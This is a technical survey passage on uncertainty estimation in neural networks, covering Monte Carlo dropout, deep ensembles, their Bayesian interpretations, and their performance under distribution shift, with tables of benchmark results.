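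Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested dropout's approximation of the posterior on a model with ten weights, small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. The exact posterior has a single peak. Dropout replaces it with 1,024 separate points, one for each combination of weights kept or set to zero. None of these points is the true model, so dropout gives the true model a probability of zero. Its divergence from the exact posterior is infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.2 for various bell-curve approximations.

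Any ensemble with finitely many members also gives zero probability to every model outside it, so the zero probability is a weaker objection than it sounds. A more serious objection is that the data do not determine where the points lie relative to one another. Once training has fixed the ten weights, the other 1,023 points follow. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading the on-off switches as part of the prior. Ordinary inference would update the switches' probabilities with data, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing the switches from the prior, so more data need not reduce the disagreement.

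### Estimating the noise, and the practical case

The fixed term 1/τ assumes that every outcome is equally noisy. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, let the network predict the noise for each input. It has two outputs, a prediction ŷ and a variance s², and training minimizes

(y − ŷ)²/(2s²) + ½ ln s²

An error of 10 gives a loss of 50 if the network predicted a variance of 1, but only 2.8 if it predicted 100. The second term of the loss stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The total variance is the average of s² over the passes plus the variance of ŷ between them. The network learns to predict the noise without labels for it, and examples with a high predicted variance have less influence on training. Kendall and Gal report improvements of 1% to 3% over networks without these estimates.

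This separates the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly, but the epistemic estimate still comes from dropout and has the same problems. Kendall and Gal argue that the noise estimate matters more with large data sets, because they remove most epistemic uncertainty, but that unfamiliar inputs still require an epistemic estimate.

The strongest argument for Monte Carlo dropout is that it needs only one training run and the memory for one network, and it works on any existing network trained with dropout. The passes can run in parallel, and if dropout comes only before the last layer, only that layer has to run more than once. Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes can give a reasonable estimate of the average. But the gain in accuracy may be small. When Gal and colleagues labelled the pixels of street scenes, many passes raised the standard overlap score only from 67.1 to 67.2 with hand-tuned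 dropout.

Researchers still use the method for this reason. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes it as easy to implement and says it requires little computation. Accuracy was clearly best at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers chose 12.5%. The rate also sets how much the passes disagree, so a rate chosen for accuracy may not give the most trustworthy uncertainty.

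### Networks trained without dropout

Developers train some large transformers, the networks behind language models, without dropout. Users can still apply dropout at prediction time, but the Bayesian argument no longer applies. Training without dropout corresponds to a dropout rate of zero, where the approximating distribution is a single point. At that rate, all T passes are identical, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input.

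A user who turns dropout on only after training has to make up a rate, and the resulting standard deviation depends on it. If the one-weight network predicts 2 after ordinary training, a rate of 1% gives a standard deviation of 0.20 and a rate of 10% gives 0.67, with the same weight and data. The network also was not trained with units missing, so the altered passes may be less accurate, much as unfamiliar views can make test-time augmentation less accurate. Their disagreement measures how sensitive the output is to missing units. That might still help rank answers by reliability, but only a test on held-out examples can show whether it does.

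The alternative is to add dropout and retrain, as the researchers did for the astronomical spectra. For a large transformer, this is practical only as fine-tuning. If most of the pretrained weights stay fixed and dropout applies only to a small added part, every pass shares any errors that come from the pretrained weights.

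## Deep ensembles, from 2016

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately, each from its own random starting weights. Its members do not share weights, unlike the passes of Monte Carlo dropout. Researchers had combined separately trained networks in this way since 1990 to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using such ensembles to estimate uncertainty.

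### The recipe

1. Build a network that outputs a probability distribution. For classification, these are the usual class probabilities. For regression, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ².
2. Train it with a proper scoring rule as the loss, usually log loss. For regression, this is the loss with a learned variance that Kendall and Gal later combined with dropout.
3. Optionally, train on adversarial examples too. For each training input, find the direction of change that raises the loss, shift every input value by 1% of its range in that direction, and keep the label.
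4. Train five such networks on all the data, each with its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples.
5. Average the five predicted distributions with equal weights.

The third step smooths predictions around the training examples. It helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, and it did little for regression.

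For regression, drawing an outcome from the averaged distribution amounts to picking a member at random and drawing from that member's distribution. The mean is therefore the average of the members' means, μ̄. Under member i, the expected value of y² is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so

variance = average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Suppose two members predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is (2 + 10)/2 − 4 = 2. Half of this variance is the noise that the members predict (aleatoric) and half is their disagreement (epistemic).

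Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the averaged distribution with one bell curve that has this mean and variance. This is convenient but can mislead. If each member's variance were 0.01, the bell curve would peak at 2, a value to which both members give almost no probability. The spread among five members also understates the disagreement, averaging 80% of the variance over all possible training runs.

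Bagging, an obvious way to make the members differ, made the results worse. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks usually improve with more data, so resampling weakens each member. It also adds variety that the ensemble hardly needs, because random initialization already leads the networks to different weights.

### Results against Monte Carlo dropout

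On the ten regression data sets Gal and Ghahramani used, the deep ensemble had a lower log loss than dropout on eight but a higher RMSE on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher RMSE to training on log loss instead of squared error. The table shows log loss for seven of the data sets. Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Data set | Dropout | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance | Five networks, disagreement only |
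|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 17.28 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 16.07 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 9.54 |
| Robot arm | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 | 2.12 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 | −5.68 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 35.78 |
| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 40.98 |

Much of deep ensembles' advantage over dropout comes from learning the variance. Dropout used one noise level for all inputs in this comparison, and on the energy, robot and naval data a single network with a learned variance clearly beat dropout. Going from one network to five improved the log loss on six of the seven data sets, by 0.03 to 0.23.

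The right-hand column shows the results when the networks predict only a mean and their disagreement is the only measure of uncertainty. The networks can agree closely on the average outcome even when individual outcomes vary widely around it. On data about song release years, intervals that should have contained 80% of the outcomes contained only 20%.

For handwritten digits and house numbers, the ensemble beat dropout with the same number of passes on accuracy, log loss and Brier score. For ImageNet, they tested only the ensemble:

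| Networks | Top-1 error (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 |

The log loss closely follows 0.77 + 0.19/M for M networks, the same pattern as in the variance formula for averages. If the pattern continues, adding more of these networks would never bring the log loss below about 0.77, and five already achieve 80% of the possible improvement over a single network.

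Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks trained on handwritten digits by having them classify images of letters. Every answer is wrong for a letter, so a good predictor should have low confidence. Adding networks to the ensemble spread out its predictions for letters much faster than adding passes did for dropout. Dropout still gave some letters a label with near certainty, so in a mix of digits and letters, its accuracy was low even among its most confident predictions. The ensemble was much more accurate on its most confident predictions. Its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Training networks separately does not help when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar one in the same way for every network.

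### Why random starts are enough

Two networks can have very different weights and still make the same predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the weights but not the output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. Networks from separate runs on CIFAR-10 had nearly unrelated weights and gave different labels to many images, although they were about equally accurate. Versions of a network saved during a single run mostly gave the same labels.

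They also varied a single trained network by using dropout, by moving its weights in random directions, and by drawing weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. In each case the predictions stayed close to those of the original network. Larger variations produced more disagreement, but they reduced accuracy more than separate training runs did. This difference in accuracy was larger for harder data sets and stronger networks.

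The difference was also large on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified house numbers, the disagreement score was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for versions saved during one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the random directions and the bell curves. Averaging predictions that hardly differ cannot reduce overconfidence, which probably explains much of dropout's trouble with unfamiliar inputs.

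The loss usually rises along a straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks. Curved paths of low loss also connect them, but the predictions change along these paths, so two networks with low training loss can classify new images differently. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that when several features would each be enough to classify an image, chance determines which ones a network learns.

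Random starting weights and random example order both contribute to the disagreement between ensemble members, and Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights matter more. It also matters when the training runs split. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that runs that share early training and then see the data in different orders can end in the same low-loss region, with no loss barrier on the straight line between them.

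Separate runs are still far from independent. If two ten-class classifiers were each right on 90% of images and made errors independently, they would disagree on about 19% of the images. Fort and colleagues found that pairs of trained networks disagree less than that. The networks share their training data and design, so they tend to fail on the same images.

### The Bayesian dispute

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, but others have since argued that the method is approximately Bayesian. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that a deep ensemble succeeds because it averages over several separate peaks of the posterior. Dropout and most other approximations cover only the area around one peak.

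In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) work out what this reading assumes for regression. Weight decay corresponds to a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so training with it leads each network to a local peak of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with equal spikes at these peaks turns the Bayesian average over all weights into a plain average over the members, which gives exactly the mean and variance derived above.

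Hoffmann and Elster call the spikes a crude approximation. A spike has no width, so it leaves out nearby weights that fit the data almost as well. Leaving them out hardly affects the total uncertainty when noise dominates, but it can make the epistemic part much too small. Their correction puts a narrow bell curve around the last-layer weights of each trained network, which adds a term to the epistemic variance and needs no retraining.

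Weighting the members equally is another problem. Suppose one member's average log loss on 1,000 training examples is 0.01 lower than another's. The total difference is 10, so if the prior density is the same for both, the posterior density is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high at the better member's parameters. A deep ensemble still gives them equal weight. A true Bayesian average would account for the width of each posterior peak as well as its height, but a deep ensemble is built without measuring either. How often training reaches a peak depends on the training procedure and may not match the peak's posterior probability.

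But equal weights can be an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true, and it shifts its weight to the best one as data accumulate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that combining models can do better when none of them is true, because the combination can represent relationships that no single member can.

Later work ties deep ensembles more closely to Bayesian inference, but a gap remains for the original 2016 recipe. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Wild and colleagues (2023) with a more rigorous link between deep ensembles and variational inference. They also cite Pearce and colleagues (2020), who pull each network's weights towards its own random draw from the prior, which makes the ensemble approximate the posterior. The 2016 recipe has no such step. Its accuracy and log loss are good whether or not one calls it Bayesian, but the Bayesian reading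 does not guarantee that the members disagree by the right amount.

### How many networks a cheaper method is worth

Five networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage, so researchers have proposed many substitutes. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, score each substitute by the size of the smallest deep ensemble with an equally good log loss. A score of 3 means the method matches an ensemble of three separately trained networks. Before scoring, they rescale every method's confidence with a temperature, so that correctable miscalibration does not affect the ranking. They trained 128 networks of each of four designs on both CIFAR collections, and 50 on ImageNet.

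The table shows scores for averages of 100 predictions on CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet. A dash marks combinations without a score.

| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of one long run | 26.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Snapshots with added noise | 28.2 | 18.8 | – |
| Snapshots close to one solution | 5.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Bell curve fitted to late training weights | 5.9 | 6.0 | – |
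| Variational inference | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |

Averaging a hundred dropout passes scored between a single network and an ensemble of two. Variational inference, which learns a bell curve for each weight, and the Laplace approximation, which derives one from the curvature of the loss, did little better. All three methods produce variations around a single solution, so these scores agree with Fort and colleagues' measurements.

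Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise the learning rate to move the network away from its current solution, then lower it and save the network. A hundred snapshots of VGG16 took 4,000 passes through the data, as many as ten ordinary training runs, and performed as well as 27 separately trained networks. The snapshots therefore took less training but need more computation per prediction, with 100 forward passes instead of 27. Gillis and Trappenberg write that snapshots typically stay near one solution. On CIFAR, scores kept rising as Ashukha and colleagues added snapshots, which suggests that snapshots can reach several solutions. On ImageNet the scores levelled off at about four, perhaps because of poorly chosen settings.

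Test-time augmentation did surprisingly well on ImageNet. One ResNet-50, with its predictions averaged over 50 random crops and mirror images, had a rescaled log loss of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks that each saw only the central crop. The single network needed a tenth of the training but five times as many passes per prediction. An ensemble of fifty networks, each given a different random view, reached 0.739, compared with 0.788 without the random views.

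All these scores come from images like the training images, so they do not show how well the methods handle unfamiliar inputs. The scores also depend on the quality of the separately trained networks used as the reference. On CIFAR-10, about 70 WideResNet snapshots performed as well as 100 of these networks, which Ashukha and colleagues take as a sign that the separate networks needed longer training.

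They did not score ensembles whose members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble, for example, stores one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that BatchEnsemble's members make nearly identical predictions, which suggests a score close to 1. But Nam and colleagues' distilled student, whose subnetworks also share most of their weights, scored 3.3.

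In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Şuteu and Şerban (2026) try to keep such members different from one another during training. The members share all the main weights but scale the network's internal features differently, and an extra loss term sets how far the scales should differ. They report that this method equals or beats deep ensembles with a fraction of the parameters and stays calibrated on damaged images. It is weaker at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The members can only reweight the features they share, so none can respond to something those features miss.

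### Calibrating after averaging

Averaging the predictions of calibrated members tends to produce an underconfident ensemble, as in the yes-or-no example in the first section. Because the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble's confidence can't exceed that level, but its accuracy usually does. If the members are right 76% of the time with 76% confidence, the ensemble might be right 79% of the time with 73% confidence.

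Single networks are often overconfident, so an ordinary deep ensemble can look well calibrated partly because two errors offset each other. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Rahaman and Thiery (2021) as finding that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

The remedy is to calibrate the average instead of the members, by applying temperature scaling to the logarithms of the averaged probabilities. With two classes, a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, so a confidence of 75% becomes 90%. Accuracy stays the same because the scaling doesn't change the top answer.

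Skipping temperature scaling can reverse a comparison of log loss. When Ashukha and colleagues added random crops to deep ensembles on ImageNet, accuracy improved but the unscaled log loss got worse. After they fitted a temperature, large ensembles with crops also had better log loss than those without.

### Four networks in a weather model

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that uses a deep ensemble. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, a September 2026 evaluation of rainfall forecasts over Africa, still describes FGN as four independently trained models.

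Each network predicts the weather six hours ahead from the two most recent states, and repeats this step until the forecast covers 15 days. At every step it also takes in 32 random numbers, which alter its internal scaling, so repeated runs of one network give different forecasts. The differences between these runs represent the unpredictability of the weather. The four networks were trained from different random starts, and the differences between them represent uncertainty about the model. In the tests, each network made 14 forecasts, 56 in total, and each forecast used the same network throughout.

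Alet and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance of the forecasts from the outcome minus half the average distance between forecasts. Lower scores are better. If two forecasts are 10 and 14 degrees and the outcome is 11, their average distance from the outcome is 2. The average distance between forecasts is also 2, counting each forecast's zero distance from itself, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

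On 2023 weather, FGN had a 6.5% lower CRPS on average than GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, and did better on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its forecasts of cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead.

Only part of this gain can come from combining networks. A single smaller network of the new kind, with GenCast's 12-hour steps, already had a CRPS 4% lower than GenCast's. The full model has four networks instead of one, about three times as many parameters in each, and shorter steps. Alet and colleagues did not measure these three changes separately, so the ensemble accounts for at most some of the remaining 2.5 percentage points.

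Each network took about 490 chip-days to train. During development, one random start produced a network whose forecasts sometimes became unstable. Alet and colleagues found the fault by checking the forecasts for 2022, discarded that network and trained a replacement from another start.

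## Ensembles under distribution shift and the comparison with one larger model, from 2019

Reliable confidence estimates matter most when the inputs differ from the training data, because networks make most of their mistakes there. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared deep ensembles with the main alternatives on such inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this benchmark as one of two that made deep ensembles the standard method. In 2022, Abe and colleagues argued that one larger network can provide the same benefits.

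### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers for images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements. To shift the image data, they corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network, the same network after temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes, and variational inference.

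The table shows expected calibration error over the damaged versions (lower quartile / median / upper quartile) and the median Brier score. Ovadia and colleagues could not get full variational inference to work on ImageNet.

| Method | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, ImageNet | Brier score, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.425 / 0.733 |
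| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.392 / 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.349 / 0.754 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | – | 0.363 / – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.299 / 0.667 |

Dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartile on both data sets, but at the upper quartile the ensemble's calibration error was about half of dropout's on ImageNet and under two thirds of dropout's on CIFAR-10. The ensemble also had the best Brier scores. On ImageNet, dropout had a worse Brier score than the single network despite being better calibrated, so its probabilities were less useful overall.

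Five networks gave most of the improvement, although on CIFAR-10 larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, still did somewhat better.

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained models on posts from ten newsgroups and tested them on posts from ten others, so every answer the models could give was wrong. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about these posts.

The advertising model predicted clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, using 37 million examples. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366 compared with 0.373 for dropout and 0.385 for a single network. But its median calibration error (0.100) was no better than the single network's (0.097), and dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more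 than 60% of the values were random.

### Why recalibration failed under shift

Temperature scaling applies one fixed correction, which the user fits on data like the training data. Suppose a two-class network is 97% confident on every ordinary photograph but right on only 90% of them. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers its confidence to 90%, matching its accuracy. On blurred photographs, the same network is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time. The fitted temperature lowers this confidence to 80%, which is still far too high. Lowering it to 60% would take a temperature of about 5.4, but the user can't know that without labelled blurred photographs.

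On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling still helped, but its calibration error ranged from 0.022 at the lower quartile to 0.180 at the upper. On the advertising data, it worsened the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence more on inputs where the members disagree more, so this correction can grow as the data shift.

### Wholly unfamiliar inputs

A method that does well on damaged photographs may still give confident answers on inputs of an entirely new kind. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Most methods gave confident answers, but variational inference was less confident. It was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. The methods ranked differently on the other data sets, so tests on digits alone are a poor guide.

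In a test on bacterial DNA, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but even when its confidence was at least 90%, fewer than 65% of its predictions were correct.

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) argued that tests on artificially damaged data reveal too little about real use, and tested the methods on intensive-care records instead. The networks predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. Groups such as epilepsy patients or emergency admissions were left out of the training data to check whether the networks would be less certain about them. All the methods failed except on newborns, who differed most from the other patients.

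They also multiplied one measurement by 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Ordinary ensembles became more certain as the multiplier grew, so their uncertainty was worse than guessing at telling corrupted records from normal ones. This is probably because a huge value dominates the sums inside every network and pushes all the predictions towards the same extreme. The exceptions included ensembles whose members are each pulled towards a different random draw from the prior, and two simple models that measure how unusual a record is.

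### The case for one larger network

Abe and colleagues questioned the usual explanation for the ensemble's success, that separately trained networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Under their quadratic measure, an ensemble's uncertainty is its members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. If disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar inputs, it should be higher on shifted images than on unshifted images with the same average uncertainty.

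They trained five copies of each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Their shifted data included ImageNetV2 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall. Once they compared images with the same average uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percent or became statistically insignificant.

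An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the members' disagreement is 0.02 on easy photographs and 0.10 on hard ones in both collections. If 10% of the familiar photographs and 40% of the shifted ones are hard, average disagreement rises from 0.028 to 0.052. It rises only because the shifted collection contains more photographs that each network is already unsure about.

This result weakens the case for reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Abe and colleagues show that under exact Bayesian inference, disagreement is higher on unfamiliar data even after controlling for the noise. An ensemble's confidence can still be useful, because its total uncertainty rises under shift.

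Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected by the same procedure. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because both improvements are measured from the same network's scores. But the correlation was about as strong as they would expect between two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

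Their third test used other researchers' finding that a network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones almost along a straight line. If ensembles had a special kind of robustness, they would lie above the line for single networks. Across more than 200 published networks and the new ones, the lines for ensembles and single networks had coefficients within 1% of each other. Neither ensembles of different designs nor dropout rose above the line.

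The evidence on calibration is weaker. A single network's expected calibration error on familiar images hardly predicts its error on shifted ones, so Abe and colleagues had to use a squared version of the measure. Even with that measure, the ImageNet networks fell into two groups, depending on their design.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Ovadia and colleagues had also tested whether their ensemble did well only because it was bigger. They doubled the number of filters in the single CIFAR-10 network and the dropout network. Neither accuracy nor calibration improved on images with medium or strong corruption, and they concluded that capacity alone does not explain the ensemble's calibration.

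Doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. The ensemble had ten times as many weights as one network. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe Abe and colleagues' wide network as four times the normal width. If that applies to every layer, it had about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the whole ensemble.

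The two teams also asked different questions. Ovadia and colleagues enlarged a network by a fixed factor and checked whether it matched the ensemble, whereas Abe and colleagues picked a network that equalled the ensemble on familiar images and checked whether the ensemble still had an advantage on shifted ones. It is quite possible that a network with twice the filters falls short of the ensemble while a much larger one matches it. The kind of shift differed too. Abe and colleagues' main results concern newly collected photographs, and most of their analysis of artificially damaged ones is in an appendix.

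Ovadia and colleagues' control does not rule out that a larger network could match the ensemble, and Abe and colleagues' pair does not show that enlarging a network reaches the same quality with fewer resources. Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network and note that training a single network of equal quality is not always straightforward. They advise choosing between the two by the resources each requires.

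Two later studies qualify the challenge but do not overturn it. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also concludes that disagreement between members is not in itself a sign of unfamiliarity for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Ensembles still detect unfamiliar images better than their members do, because each member misses different ones. Averaging the members' values of a score designed for detection worked better still. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that an ensemble's gain over a single model in El Niño forecasting grew as the climate shifted further from the training data. That supports Ovadia and colleagues' result, but it does not show how the ensemble would compare with one larger network.

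Methods that approximate an ensemble with fewer resources may not improve on a single network. On CIFAR-10, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images.

### How much disagreement a vote needs

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, asked how someone who has trained one network can tell whether more would be worth the cost. They relate two quantities:

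relative gain = (average member's error − error of the vote) / average member's error

disagreement ratio = share of inputs on which two members differ / average member's error

For K classes they prove that

[2(K−1)·ratio − (3K−4)] / K ≤ relative gain ≤ ratio

With two classes, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. If the members are wrong on 10% of inputs and two of them differ on 15%, the ratio is 1.5, so the vote removes at least half of the errors. If they differ on 3%, the ratio is 0.3 and the vote removes at most 30% of the errors. With ten classes, the lower limit guarantees a gain only when the ratio exceeds 1.44.

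The proof needs a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Roughly, inputs on which a minority of the members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which a similarly sized majority are wrong. Three voters would violate it if exactly two of them were wrong more often than exactly one was. All the ensembles they checked met the condition on held-out data, and in six of eight settings the gain rose almost linearly with the ratio.

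Gains from ensembling were largest when the members were just large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Beyond that point, larger members disagreed less relative to their error. For ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the ratio of disagreement to error fell below 1 only when no member made any training errors. The ratio was also below 1 for 25 BERT language models fine-tuned on small data sets.

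Random forests are an exception. A tree stops growing once it has separated its training examples, so the ratio levels off instead of falling, whereas a network can always be made wider. This helps explain why averaging remained valuable for trees while its benefit for large networks came to be disputed. However, the theorem applies to votes for labels, and an ensemble can improve its probabilities without changing many labels.

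### Ensembles of very wide models

Dern and colleagues offer a theory of why large members gain little from averaging. They study a simplified network with one hidden layer of D units. The hidden units' weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. If D is larger than the number of training examples N, many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest weights.

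Call the model's prediction for some input f_D, and the prediction of an infinitely wide model f_∞. Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,

average of f_D over random hidden units = f_∞

An infinite ensemble of such models therefore predicts exactly the same as one infinitely wide model. It also follows that

variance of f_D = average of (f_D − f_∞)²

Disagreement between ensemble members measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider, but not necessarily how much the model would learn from more data.

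An ensemble of M models with D units each has the same average prediction as one model with M·D units, so only their variances differ. When the units' outputs follow a bell curve, the variance of a model with D units is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where N is the number of training examples. With 100 training examples, the average of four 200-unit models has variance proportional to 1/(4 × 99), or 1/396, while one 800-unit model has a clearly lower variance, proportional to 1/699. With 2,000 units per member, the figures are 1/7,596 for the ensemble and 1/7,899 for the single model, so dividing the units among several models makes little difference.

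Bell-curve features also make disagreement proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method. Dern and colleagues show that this does not hold for features in general. With ReLU units, the two differed substantially over the tested range of inputs.

The equivalence fails when the members have fewer units than training examples. Averaging then acts like a penalty on large weights, and a wider model without the penalty does not reproduce this effect. Researchers developed the early ensemble methods under conditions closer to these.

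Real networks also train their hidden layers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Dern and colleagues tested small networks on 12,000 records of Californian house prices and found that ensembles and single networks with the same number of parameters had roughly the same error. The theorem assumes little or no penalty on the weights, but Dern and colleagues cite Ruben and colleagues (2024) as finding that ensembles also have little advantage when the penalty is optimally tuned.

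### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

If wide networks all approach the same prediction, an ensemble of them will look certain whether or not it should. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this the collapse of epistemic uncertainty. He first shows it in a case where the cause is clear, by dividing many independent networks into groups and treating each group's average as one member of an ensemble. An average of M networks has 1/M the variance of a single network, so larger groups disagree less with each other, even though the networks within each group still disagree.

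Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero. Disagreement also became slightly worse at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. When the networks were wider, their predictions differed less on digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an "implicit ensemble" because its layers add up the outputs of many units, much as an ensemble averages the outputs of its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

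To test this, he looked for smaller networks inside a single wide one. He learned ten masks, each keeping some rows and columns of the weight matrices, so that every masked network classified digits well and the masks differed as much as possible. The ten masked networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. But their combined uncertainty was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's confidence, perhaps because the masks left out some of its weights.

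The experiment shows that one network can contain varied subnetworks, but the training of the masks rewarded variety, so it does not show that the network normally works by averaging them. Kirsch acknowledges this and notes that other explanations may fit. It is also uncertain how much the collapse matters in practice. Among networks trained on digits, wider ones were slightly better at detecting images of clothing, even though their disagreement had shrunk. Detection depends on disagreement being higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and this can remain true while both fall. But a fixed alarm threshold chosen for small networks would miss more unfamiliar inputs as the networks grew.

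### Graph networks that agree too much

Ensemble members can also agree too much when they are not especially large. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five graph neural networks on eight data sets of graphs, such as molecules, road networks and linked documents. These networks make predictions by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes.

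In image classification, earlier studies had found that an ensemble gives the true answer about 20% more probability than a single network does. The improvement was below 1% for graph classification, and typically about 5% for regression, where it reached at most 14%.

Most of this small gain came from better predicted means. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the variance predicted by one randomly chosen member. On two of the three regression data sets in this test, this combination had nearly the same log loss as the full ensemble. Ensembling sometimes improved accuracy but worsened calibration. For a property of small molecules, the ensemble reduced the typical error from 0.384 to 0.362 but raised the calibration error from 0.568 to 0.595.

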